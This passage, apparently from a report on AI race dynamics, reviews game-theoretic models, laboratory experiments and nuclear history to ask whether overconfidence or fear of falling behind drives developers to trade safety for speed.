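The opposite mistake, overconfidence by the leader, can make a race either safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the rival notices. Suppose the rival is at 1.2 but the leader believes it is at 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, which lowers its score to 0.6 and lets the rival overtake it. At an enmity of 1, a rival that doesn't notice the mistake takes no precautions, because it expects to lose if it takes any. It then unexpectedly wins with an AI that is certain to cause a disaster. A rival that does notice can win with a safety level of almost 0.6, which puts the risk of disaster at about 40%, compared with 70% if both teams were well informed.

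### How much a small lead matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team may stumble on the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues' article, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, adds this luck to the model. Call each side's capability minus its safety level its performance. If the two sides' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first side wins with probability

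*e*^(*mk*₁) ÷ (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is zero, all competitors are equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the race approaches the earlier model, where even the slightest lead guarantees a win.

The next table applies this formula to two sides that know each other's capabilities, with enmity again at 1.

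| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.3 wins | Risk of disaster if the sides are equally capable | Risk of disaster if their capabilities are 0.9 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 82% | 60% | 24% |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 27% |

When decisiveness is 2, equal rivals have no reason to cut corners because it wins them too few extra races. The only danger comes from a laggard that takes risks to make up its 0.9 deficit. When decisiveness is 10, equal rivals give up most of their safety, and learning that a race is close becomes much more dangerous.

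In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness, or how strongly a performance lead determines who wins, reaches about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.3 wins 86% of the time. Above it, secrecy is safer. Under secrecy, most of the risk comes from weak sides that gamble because they assume they are behind, and they keep gambling even when small leads matter less. Openness removes much of that danger because sides that know they are far apart compete less. But it adds a danger when sides learn they are level, and this outweighs the benefit once small leads matter enough.

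Openness doesn't always add much risk. The simulation sets the maximum capability at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. With those values and no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of disaster just under 50% whether or not the sides know each other's capabilities. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, as in the first table, openness adds a little over eight percentage points to the risk before rounding. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the crossover at 6 is best read only as evidence that a crossover exists.

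Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end or when the next system only refines the last. If they are right, the same disclosure could make a race less intense in its early years but more intense later.

Actors can also misjudge how decisive the race is, even when they know exactly who is ahead. Two equal rivals in a race with a decisiveness of 2 should take full precautions. If both believe the decisiveness is 10, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises from 0% to 80%. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the danger in this way. They suggest that a state might also cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it doesn't believe so itself.

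In both models so far, only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's matters too, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. This makes the race more dangerous. If neither side knows anything about capabilities and the outcome depends equally on both safety levels, the 0% chance of disaster in the first table rises to 50%, because each side still loses as much speed by being cautious but gets only half the benefit.

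In the last section's worked game, a second source of danger made pausing more attractive because a side could stop and remove its own contribution to the risk. Sides in this model can only choose how carefully to race, which is why the result here is different.

### What laggards do when they learn they are behind

Telling a competitor that it is far behind might persuade it to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this idea to a 2019 paper by Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir, in which competitors in a contest lasting many rounds learn about their prospects as they go. If the laggard leaves the prize to its opponent, the danger falls. A sobering estimate helps most in this case, because the laggard was continuing only because it overestimated its chances.

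The same paper also gives a reason for leaders to stay quiet. A leader that demonstrates a breakthrough shows its rivals that they are behind, but also that the problem can be solved. A laggard that had doubted that the technology was possible may then compete harder.

Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard's reaction depends on its capability and on enmity. In their model, two states can deploy a risky technology at any point or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win even by taking risks, it waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe version. In that case the danger would fall if the laggard caught up, because it could then compete without taking as much risk.

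A level race is the most dangerous kind in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but not in Stafford and colleagues'. In the latter, a laggard can wait and learn, and a state that has caught up has a good chance of winning later with safer technology. Armstrong and colleagues model a single contest, so competitors have no later chance to win. Whether a close AI race is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the competitors believe they have time to wait.

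### Racing when nobody is overconfident

In the models so far, actors can race more or less carefully, but success is always worth having. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which success may not be worth having. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

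Wioletta Dziuda explains that the firms don't stop because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, "so they may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026, published by the policy school where two of the three economists work). Suppose, for example, that five equal firms are competing and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. The winner gains 5 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 20 if there is one. Reaching AGI is then worth 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −1.25 to the winner. Each firm in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.2 × 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 20 = −4.25 on average. A firm that stays out still faces the catastrophe risk, so staying out is worth −0.25 × 20 = −5.

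Every firm in the example knows that its chance of winning is 20% and that the industry as a whole should stop. But as in the worked game, each firm's reason to keep racing depends on the danger staying the same when one side stops. If one firm's withdrawal cut the risk to 21%, staying out would be worth −4.20 to that firm, and it should withdraw. A company that says its own withdrawal would change nothing is therefore making a factual claim, and its whole case for racing may depend on that claim.

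A firm in this position would pass the restraint test from the first section, because it would welcome a limit that bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point about AI companies that ask for regulation, arguing that common rules can relieve the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. In the model, a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

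David Tan, a finance researcher, studied a similar trap between two states. Standard investment theory recommends waiting when an irreversible project is very uncertain, and Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead. Suppose deploying AGI costs *I*, the prize is worth *V*, the AI is safe with probability *π*, and a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

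*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

As in the worked game, the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a catastrophe lowers it by 100. A state would rather go first than second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. With a prize of 10, going first is worth −13 and going second is worth −20, so each state hurries toward an outcome it would rather avoid. Because the size of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between going first and second, Tan expects that a serious but survivable accident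 would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

This is fear of falling behind without any overconfidence. It depends on each state believing that if it waits, the other will deploy immediately and no more safely. If the rival would wait too, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −20. Tan's result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. Guaranteeing the second state a share of the prize reduces the advantage of going first, but with these numbers the suicide region disappears only when the share reaches about 49%. At 40%, a state still prefers to go first for any prize above 6.25.

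Tan also considers the case where each state believes it is the safer developer. A state that thinks its own AI would be safe with probability *π*₁, and its rival's with probability *π*₂, gains an extra *D*(*π*₁ − *π*₂) from going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the same example, a state that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe by over one percentage point would rather go first even if the prize is worthless. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger this incentive, so an actor that takes the danger seriously may hurry most.

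If two rivals each think they are the safer one, at least one has ranked itself too high, an error Moore and Healy call overplacement. This error is about safety, so an actor can make it even while expecting to lose the race. Better estimates of who is ahead wouldn't correct it, but comparable safety tests might.

Like Emery-Xu and colleagues, Tan finds that information about a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous. If reliable monitoring shows early in the race that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and concentrate on safety. But a laggard that learns through monitoring that its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system before it loses everything.

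### Whether the prize is worth racing for

Both models start from payoffs that make racing worthwhile once others race. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether AI developers face such payoffs. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that the speed of AI companies proves only that they think speed benefits them, though people cite it as proof that it does. Similarly, chess players could compete fiercely even if all the prizes in the hall were for checkers.

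Grace compares AI to wooden horses that rival cities are dragging through their gates. Each city hurries because its enemies might get the treasure inside a horse first, but the horse may contain enemy soldiers. Grace argues that a city shouldn't want the biggest horse in its square just because other cities are pulling them in. She objects to using the word "race" to excuse imposing great risks on other people or to justify not trying to coordinate with rivals.

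For her to be right under Tan's formula, a catastrophe would have to hurt the state that caused it more than its rival. Tan assumes that it hurts both equally, whoever causes it. Suppose instead that when an AI escapes control, the state that built it loses 200 and the other state loses 100. With a prize of 10, going first is now worth −33 and going second is still worth −20. Even a selfish state should then let its rival go first, unless the prize is worth more than 26.25.

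The disagreement therefore depends partly on what kind of disaster people expect. If it would kill everyone, the builder suffers no more than anybody else, and Tan's cancellation holds. If it would begin with a company losing control of its own computers, or a government losing control of its own army, the builder has a reason to be cautious whatever its rivals do. Haste could also be a mistake because, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue, visible caution slows rivals down. An actor that ignores this effect will overestimate what it gains by hurrying.

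Grace identifies an error that neither overconfidence about winning nor fear of falling behind quite describes. An actor could judge its chances perfectly and know exactly what its rivals intend, yet still race because it is wrong about what the winner gets. Fear would be part of its motive, but correcting its beliefs about the prize would be most useful. Grace doesn't estimate the payoffs or try to prove that racing is a mistake.

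### Different beliefs behind the same conduct

The models by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and by Tan show that fear is enough to cause a race. Actors who judge their chances accurately can still race toward an outcome they all consider bad, so a race that looks irrational doesn't prove that somebody is overconfident. The models don't show that fear is driving the AI race, because the modelers assumed accurate beliefs and did not test whether real companies hold them.

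Even in a model, conduct alone can't reveal the belief behind it. Suppose one of two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses a safety level of 0.6, with enmity at 1. If capabilities are secret, the team may really have a capability of 1.2, or it may have 1.5 and underrate itself, or 1.0 and overrate itself. If capabilities are open, it may lead by 0.6, or it may lead by 0.9 and overestimate its rival.

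A race doesn't require beliefs about rivals. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers that mostly copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the prize is close and developers who skip safety work move 1.5 times as fast, safe development would be better for everyone once the risk of a ruinous setback passes 33%, but copying still favors unsafe development until the risk reaches about 78%. Between those two levels, developers race because they copy others who did well by racing. When the prize is very far away, safe development tends to prevail at much lower levels of risk, because the gains from each round matter more than the final prize.

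Most of these models also leave out the decision to enter the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume both states are already competing and leave entry to future work, noting that most countries have never invested in a nuclear weapons program. Overconfidence could matter a great deal in that decision. A company that correctly put its chance of winning at 5% might never start, while one that believed it had a 30% chance might raise the money and join. Overconfidence would then explain why there were so many competitors, even if fear kept each of them from slowing down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 67% when each team knows only its own capability.

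## What experiments with human players found

The models in the last section rest on assumptions about what each side believed. Experiments let researchers watch what people do when real money is at stake and ask them what they expect. Most of the players were students or paid online workers competing for small sums, so they are poor stand-ins for executives and ministers. But researchers can change one feature of a contest while keeping the rest the same, which nobody can do with the real AI race.

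### Confidence and the decision to compete

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo repeatedly asked groups of 12 to 16 players whether they wanted to enter a market with limited capacity. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If the capacity was four and nine players entered, the five losers lost $50 in total, so entrants as a group broke even. A tenth entrant would put the group at a loss. In some rounds the ranking was random, and in others it depended on how well players did on puzzles or quiz questions.

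More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. The prize, the penalty and the capacity were the same in both kinds of round, so the most likely explanation is that many players expected to beat the others in the room. Players also forecast how many people would enter, and their forecasts were reasonably good, so they had not simply overlooked the competition. The increase in entry was largest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter, apparently because they forgot that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason.

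The founders of AI companies and their rivals also chose to compete, so the founders may make the same mistake. But later market-entry experiments, some of them by Don Moore, found that contests with easy tasks drew too many entrants, at the expense of contests with hard ones. This fits Moore and Healy's finding that people tend to underrate themselves against others when a task is hard. Since building advanced AI is very hard, this bias might keep people out of the race. The experiments show that overconfidence can draw too many people into a contest, but they don't show that this has happened in AI or test how carefully people behave after entering.

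Dominic Johnson, who had argued in *Overconfidence and War* that leaders overrate their chances, tested the idea with colleagues in a 2006 wargame experiment. Before playing, 200 players predicted how they would rank against one another. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who went on to start wars predicted an average rank of 60, and those who avoided war predicted 75, so both groups overrated themselves. Players who expected to rank higher also tended to perform worse.

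Johnson and colleagues measured both expected success and aggression in the same people, so their study is the most direct evidence that overconfidence leads to conflict. The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not assign players their level of confidence. A player who was already planning a surprise attack might have predicted a high rank because of the plan. Men were both more overconfident and more aggressive than women, so some other difference between the sexes could explain part of the link. Players could attack each other, so an attacker who expected to win may also have feared being attacked first.

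### Striking first with nothing to gain

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) designed a game in which attacking brings no profit. Two strangers start with 1,500 yen each, and either may press a button within 60 seconds. If neither does, both keep their money. Otherwise, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and cannot strike back. A player who presses the button must therefore want to hurt the other or be afraid of being attacked first.

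Almost half of the players struck when both could, but only 1 in 26 did when the other player couldn't. Players who wanted to hurt someone would have struck in both versions, so fear explains most of the strikes.

Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same experiments, writes that players had no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. But since almost half of them struck, a player who expected to be hit had a good chance of being right. Suppose *q* is the chance that the other player will strike, both are equally fast, and a player cares only about average earnings. A player who strikes loses 100 yen if the other holds back and 550 yen on average if both strike. A player who waits loses 1,000 yen if the other strikes. Striking first is therefore the better choice when

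100(1 − *q*) + 550*q* < 1,000*q*,

which works out to *q* > 18%. With almost half of players striking, the fear was accurate and acting on it saved money. As in the stag hunt, each player's fear gave the other a good reason to be afraid.

Two later experiments used different stakes. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi ran the game with 176 Japanese students. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues compared individuals with groups of three. The table gives their results for one person facing another.

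| Experiment | Starting money | Cost of striking | Loss if struck | Striking pays if the other's chance of striking is above | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013) | 1,500 yen | 100 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | Almost half |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) | 1,000 yen | 100 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues (2016) | 500 yen | 100 yen | 400 yen | 40% | About 40% |

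In the 2017 experiment, strikes were so rare that players who pressed the button lost money on average by doing so. Fear was therefore exaggerated in that version of the game, though it was well founded in another. The strike rate varied even within the 2013 study, and was only about 30% in a version that first sorted players into groups. The rates vary too much to predict how many people would strike in a new situation, but strikes were far more common in every version where both players could strike than in the version where only one could.

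The game doesn't completely rule out overconfidence as a reason for striking. Striking works only for whoever presses first, so a player who expects to be faster has more reason to do it. With the 2016 stakes, a player who expects to win 90% of button races should strike if he thinks the other is more than 27% likely to strike, instead of 40%. If he puts that chance at 30%, either a more modest view of his own speed or a little reassurance about the other player would stop him. Disabling the other player's button removes the reason to strike, whether or not a player is confident. The result of 1 in 26 therefore shows that a threat was necessary, but confidence may still have played a part when the threat was there.

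In an experiment by Mifune and colleagues, one person facing a group of three struck about as often as one person facing another. The researchers had expected more strikes against groups, since earlier research had found that people think groups are more aggressive. The groups struck about twice as often as anyone else, but only when they faced a lone individual. The researchers suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected a frightened individual to attack. If so, the stronger side attacked because it overestimated the weaker side's fear. Another explanation they offer is that a group had three times as much money to lose in total.

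### When the rival has a nationality

*War or Peace?* (Jing and colleagues, 2017) brought the history between countries into the laboratory by having 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students play the strike game against people from all three countries. A player who was struck lost everything. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked their own compatriots. Students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive also struck more often. By contrast, Simunovic and colleagues and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) found no extra hostility toward outsiders when the groups were arbitrary. The latter grouped players by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

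Jing and colleagues tried in two ways to tell whether players struck out of fear or malice. Players who had struck could switch to a blue button, which cost both sides the same small amount and ruined nobody. This option would satisfy a player who had struck out of fear, but not one who wanted to do harm. The researchers also asked how likely players would be to strike someone who couldn't strike back. They concluded that the strikes were mainly defensive.

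In a second experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews about economic ties between the United States and China before playing. Those who saw a more positive portrayal struck Chinese players less often, but their behavior toward Japanese players didn't change. Those who saw a more negative portrayal became angrier at China's rise and struck more often. The interviews probably didn't change anyone's opinion of their own reaction time, so this is better evidence than a correlation would be that beliefs about a rival's intentions affect whether people attack. But because the negative portrayal made people angrier, the extra strikes may not have come from fear.

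None of these games has a prize for winning, so they are good for isolating fear but can't be used to compare it with ambition. They show that fear can be enough to make people attack, but not how much of a real race it explains.

### Buying weapons nobody needs

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race to a first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, two players each earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars from lotteries and could spend a dollar on a "rocket". A player with more rockets than the other could pay $1.50 to strike, which wiped out the other's past lottery earnings and 90% of the value of the lotteries still to come. If they had the same number, a strike by either ruined both. Rockets earned nothing, so two players who cared only about money, and trusted that the other did too, would never have bought one.

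Strikes became much more common when one player started half a rocket ahead, so the two could never have equal stockpiles. They became less common when neither player could see the other's stockpile, although players didn't buy significantly fewer rockets. Trade between the players also reduced strikes but not necessarily the cost of the arms race.

Uneven races were dangerous in Abbink and colleagues' game because the leader could destroy the rival without being destroyed, and had a reason to do so if it expected the rival to keep trying to catch up. A leader that expected to buy two more rockets just to stay ahead would save 50 cents by striking immediately. The models in which a level race is the most dangerous kind differ because a leader can spend its lead on safety. Secrecy made players in the game safer because a player who struck without knowing the other's strength risked destroying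 himself. A company that releases a model too early faces no such automatic retaliation, so the secrecy finding can't be applied to AI without a reason to expect the same effect.

Abbink and colleagues attribute the arming and the strikes to fear, mainly because players could not make money from either. In an earlier first-strike game that Abbink ran with another colleague, up to 80% of players struck. In both studies, the experimenters inferred the motive from the payoffs.

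### A race with safe and unsafe steps

Fernández Domingos and Han designed their experiment to resemble an AI race. In the game, each player ran a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

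Unsafe development also paid better in the short run: a player who chose Unsafe earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept its small earnings from each round and faced no such risk.

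Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The results supported neither of the two predictions they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted that they would choose Safe more often at 90%. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured with a choice among six gambles, also didn't predict their choices in the race.

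The researchers added the 10% version after seeing that behavior differed from their original model. Players in that version chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, though one caption in the paper reverses the difference. The difference was just significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for the players' backgrounds and the state of the race. The researchers also ran the three versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but only 23% in the 60% version, so it is hard to be sure that the lower risk caused the extra Unsafe choices.

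With both predictions unsupported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Such exploratory analysis can suggest ideas to test, but it is more likely than a test of a prediction to turn up a pattern by chance. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In the two fullest versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.90 and 1.83 times as high if a rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round (log-odds coefficients of 0.640 and 0.607). A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing Unsafe would then choose it about 65% of the time. These figures apply to a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average.

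The preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout, gives a weaker result. A rival's Unsafe choice raises the odds that a player then chooses Unsafe by only about a third (coefficient 0.282, p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. The effect is in the same direction, though, and people often copy their opponent's last move in other repeated games.

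Copying fits the spiral model, in which each side responds to the other's aggression. But players may have copied out of fear, to punish the rival, or because the rival's choice made Unsafe seem normal, and the experiment can't show which.

### Did falling behind drive the unsafe choices?

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, makes a stronger claim than its data support. In the full version of the analysis that included the player's first-round choice, each step of a lead lowered the log odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). In the full version without that choice, the reduction was 0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). Both coefficients apply only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Adding the paper's interaction terms gives the effect in other situations.

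| What happened in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead, allowing for the first-round choice | The same, without allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% | −21% |
| The player chose Safe, the rival Unsafe | −8% | −4% |
| The player chose Unsafe, the rival Safe | +19% | +23% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% | +28% |

Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again (the two relevant coefficients, −0.296 and +0.466, add up to +0.170). The same was true when both had chosen Unsafe. The paper doesn't report the uncertainty of these sums, so the increases may not be reliably different from zero. But after two Safe choices, being further ahead had a negative effect, and the difference between that effect and the positive one after the player alone had chosen Unsafe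 is statistically significant.

The situation that best supports the title, in which both players chose Safe, was also fairly uncommon. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, so if their choices had been independent, this would have happened in only about 17% of rounds. The real share was probably somewhat higher because rivals tended to behave alike. In two simpler versions of the analysis, which estimate a single effect of position across all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

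Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules made this inevitable, so it isn't evidence against the paper's title. Both players complete the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so whoever finishes ahead must have chosen Unsafe more often. For the same reason, a player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe exactly two more times than the rival. Players who like Unsafe development will therefore tend to be in front and to keep choosing it, which could hide a tendency for people to take more risks when behind. Controlling for each player's first choice partly corrects for this, and it strengthens the result after two Safe rounds. The experiment may therefore understate any effect of falling behind, but it doesn't establish that there is one. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading the associations as causal.

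Even a clear effect of position might not come from fear. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to win could choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 units a round at no risk. For a player certain to win a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, however, each Unsafe choice added six percentage points to the chance of losing about 115 units, an expected loss of about 7 units for a gain of 1.4. The payoffs alone therefore gave players who were far behind a reason to choose Unsafe and secure leaders a reason to avoid it. Earlier contest experiments cited by Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning.

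In some cases, fear of falling behind would have been a mistake, because narrowly losing the race was better on average than winning it. Suppose the maximum risk is 90%, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other chooses Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on. The second player stays half a step behind and loses the race. If the race lasts nine rounds, that player keeps 16.6 units. The winner would have 118.4 units but has a 90% chance of losing them all, which leaves an average of 11.8. Yet players in the version with a 90% maximum risk chose Unsafe just as often as when the maximum was 60%. They may have been afraid of losing, attracted by the prize, or unable to work out the odds.

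Fernández Domingos and Han didn't ask players how likely they thought they were to win. After the race, they asked players for the reasons behind their choices, whether the rival's choices had affected them, and whether they had expected the rival to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. They don't report the answers, so they infer fear from players' positions in the race and can't rule out overconfidence.

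The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no reason to worry that a careless rival would harm them. If anything, a rival's setback should have been a relief, though the player who lost the race did not receive the prize as a result. In most of the models discussed earlier, a catastrophe hurts everyone, so an actor may fear a rival's carelessness as much as its success.

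### Role-playing an AI race

Role-play exercises are more realistic than a choice between two buttons, but they give researchers much less control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, held from 2020 to 2024. Participants act out possible futures in which companies and governments develop increasingly powerful AI. The people who ran the games report that races tended to be destabilizing and that players often reached international agreements, which then proved hard to sustain.

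That pattern suggests that many participants wanted restraint but couldn't rely on it, which is closer to fear than to overconfidence. The evidence is weak because facilitators summarized the games from memory and had no comparison group, such as one in which agreements were easy to enforce. The designers also decided how fast the technology advanced and what a lead was worth, so a race in the game may partly reflect their view of AI. Participants may also have raced because the exercise seemed to be about racing. These games can show better than a laboratory experiment which problems come up when people negotiate freely, such as how much depends on cybersecurity.

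### An experiment that would separate the motives

Johnson and colleagues measured how well players expected to do but did not vary the threat they faced. Simunovic and colleagues did vary it, without measuring how fast players thought they were. To separate overconfidence from fear, an experiment should measure players' beliefs about winning and independently vary how much they can rely on their rivals to hold back.

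Suppose two players compete for 100 units. Each takes a quiz, then estimates the chance of having outscored the other and is paid for accuracy. They then decide whether to race. If either races, there is a 20% chance that both get nothing. Otherwise, if both raced, the higher scorer gets 90 and the lower scorer gets 10, and if only one raced, the racer gets 95 and the other gets 5. If neither races, each gets 50. Without an enforceable agreement, racing pays better whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

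The experimenter would offer half of the players a pact that stops both from racing if both sign it. Separately, the experimenter would tell half of the players how their quiz score compared with everyone else's. This creates four groups:

- no pact and no information about the scores
- a pact but no information
- information but no pact
- both a pact and information.

If a player's chance of outscoring the rival is *p*, a race between both players earns that player an average of 0.8 × (10 + 80*p*), or 8 + 64*p*, units. At even odds that is 40 units, less than the 50 that the pact guarantees. A player who cares only about average earnings should refuse the pact only if *p* is above about 66%. Asking players to sign is therefore a version of the restraint test, but with a record of each player's estimate of *p*.

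In a hypothetical result, 95% of players race with neither a pact nor information, 60% refuse the pact when offered it without information, and 35% refuse it when they also know how they scored. The fall from 95% to 60% would measure how much racing came from a lack of assurance. The fall from 60% to 35% would measure how much came from mistaken confidence. The remaining 35% could still be rational, since about a third of players have a better than 66% chance against a random opponent. The group with information but no pact would show whether information alone reduces racing. It shouldn't in this game, because even a player who expects to lose does better by racing than by being the only one to hold back.

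The experimenter could also vary how hard the quiz is. Moore and Healy's findings imply that players would overestimate their chances of beating others after an easy quiz and underestimate them after a hard one. If more players refused the pact after an easy quiz, inflated confidence would be the cause, since the quiz's difficulty doesn't change the payoffs or the rival's trustworthiness. Asking players to estimate their chances might make them more cautious, so some should face the same choice without being asked for an estimate.

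To test the effect of falling behind, the experimenter should assign head starts at random, as Abbink and colleagues did with their half rocket, so that a player's position doesn't depend on earlier choices. A setback should also hurt both players, so that the player who is behind has something to lose by taking risks.

Such an experiment would need more players than Fernández Domingos and Han had. If about half of the players raced, an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points would require roughly 390 players in each of the four groups, or about 1,560 in total. Advertising a contest of skill would be a good way to recruit some of them, because Camerer and Lovallo found the most excess entry among people who had volunteered for one, and the people who start AI companies have, in effect, volunteered for one too.

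## What nuclear history shows about wrong estimates of a rival

Governments have declassified many of the estimates that guided their nuclear weapons programs, so historians can compare what leaders believed about a rival with what the rival had. American officials made large errors in both directions. They overestimated Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb during the Second World War, underestimated Soviet progress after the war, and overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

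### The race with Germany

The American and British bomb projects began because scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about the German program. He assumed that German scientists knew what his own knew and might have started sooner. His warning also helped him argue for the faster American program he wanted.

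Germany and the United States were at a similar stage of nuclear research until about the time the United States moved to production. Around then, German officials decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare in wartime, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept only a modest research program on reactors.

The German scientists were overconfident. After the war the Allies interned ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the internees believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news from Hiroshima. The Allies had feared they were behind and raced, while the Germans worked slowly. Germany had other reasons to go slowly, especially cost, so this doesn't prove that confidence slowed it down.

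By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was not making meaningful progress toward an atomic bomb. Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies to look for German nuclear research, began in Italy. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists told the mission that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade. But General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he couldn't accept the British conclusion as final while there were still reports that Germany had enough raw material and had taken an early interest in the subject.

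Alsos found much stronger evidence when it reached Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American test. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who recalled "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. Groves seems to have waited for complete proof until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German laboratories and scientists.

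### Why the work went on without a rival

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left the project in December 1944 because he had joined it only to deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

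Fear of Germany explains why the American atomic bomb project started and why it sped up in 1942, but not why it continued at full speed in 1945. The United States had no nuclear rival by then, so at least some of that speed must have come from other motives, including the wish to end a war in which American soldiers were still dying.

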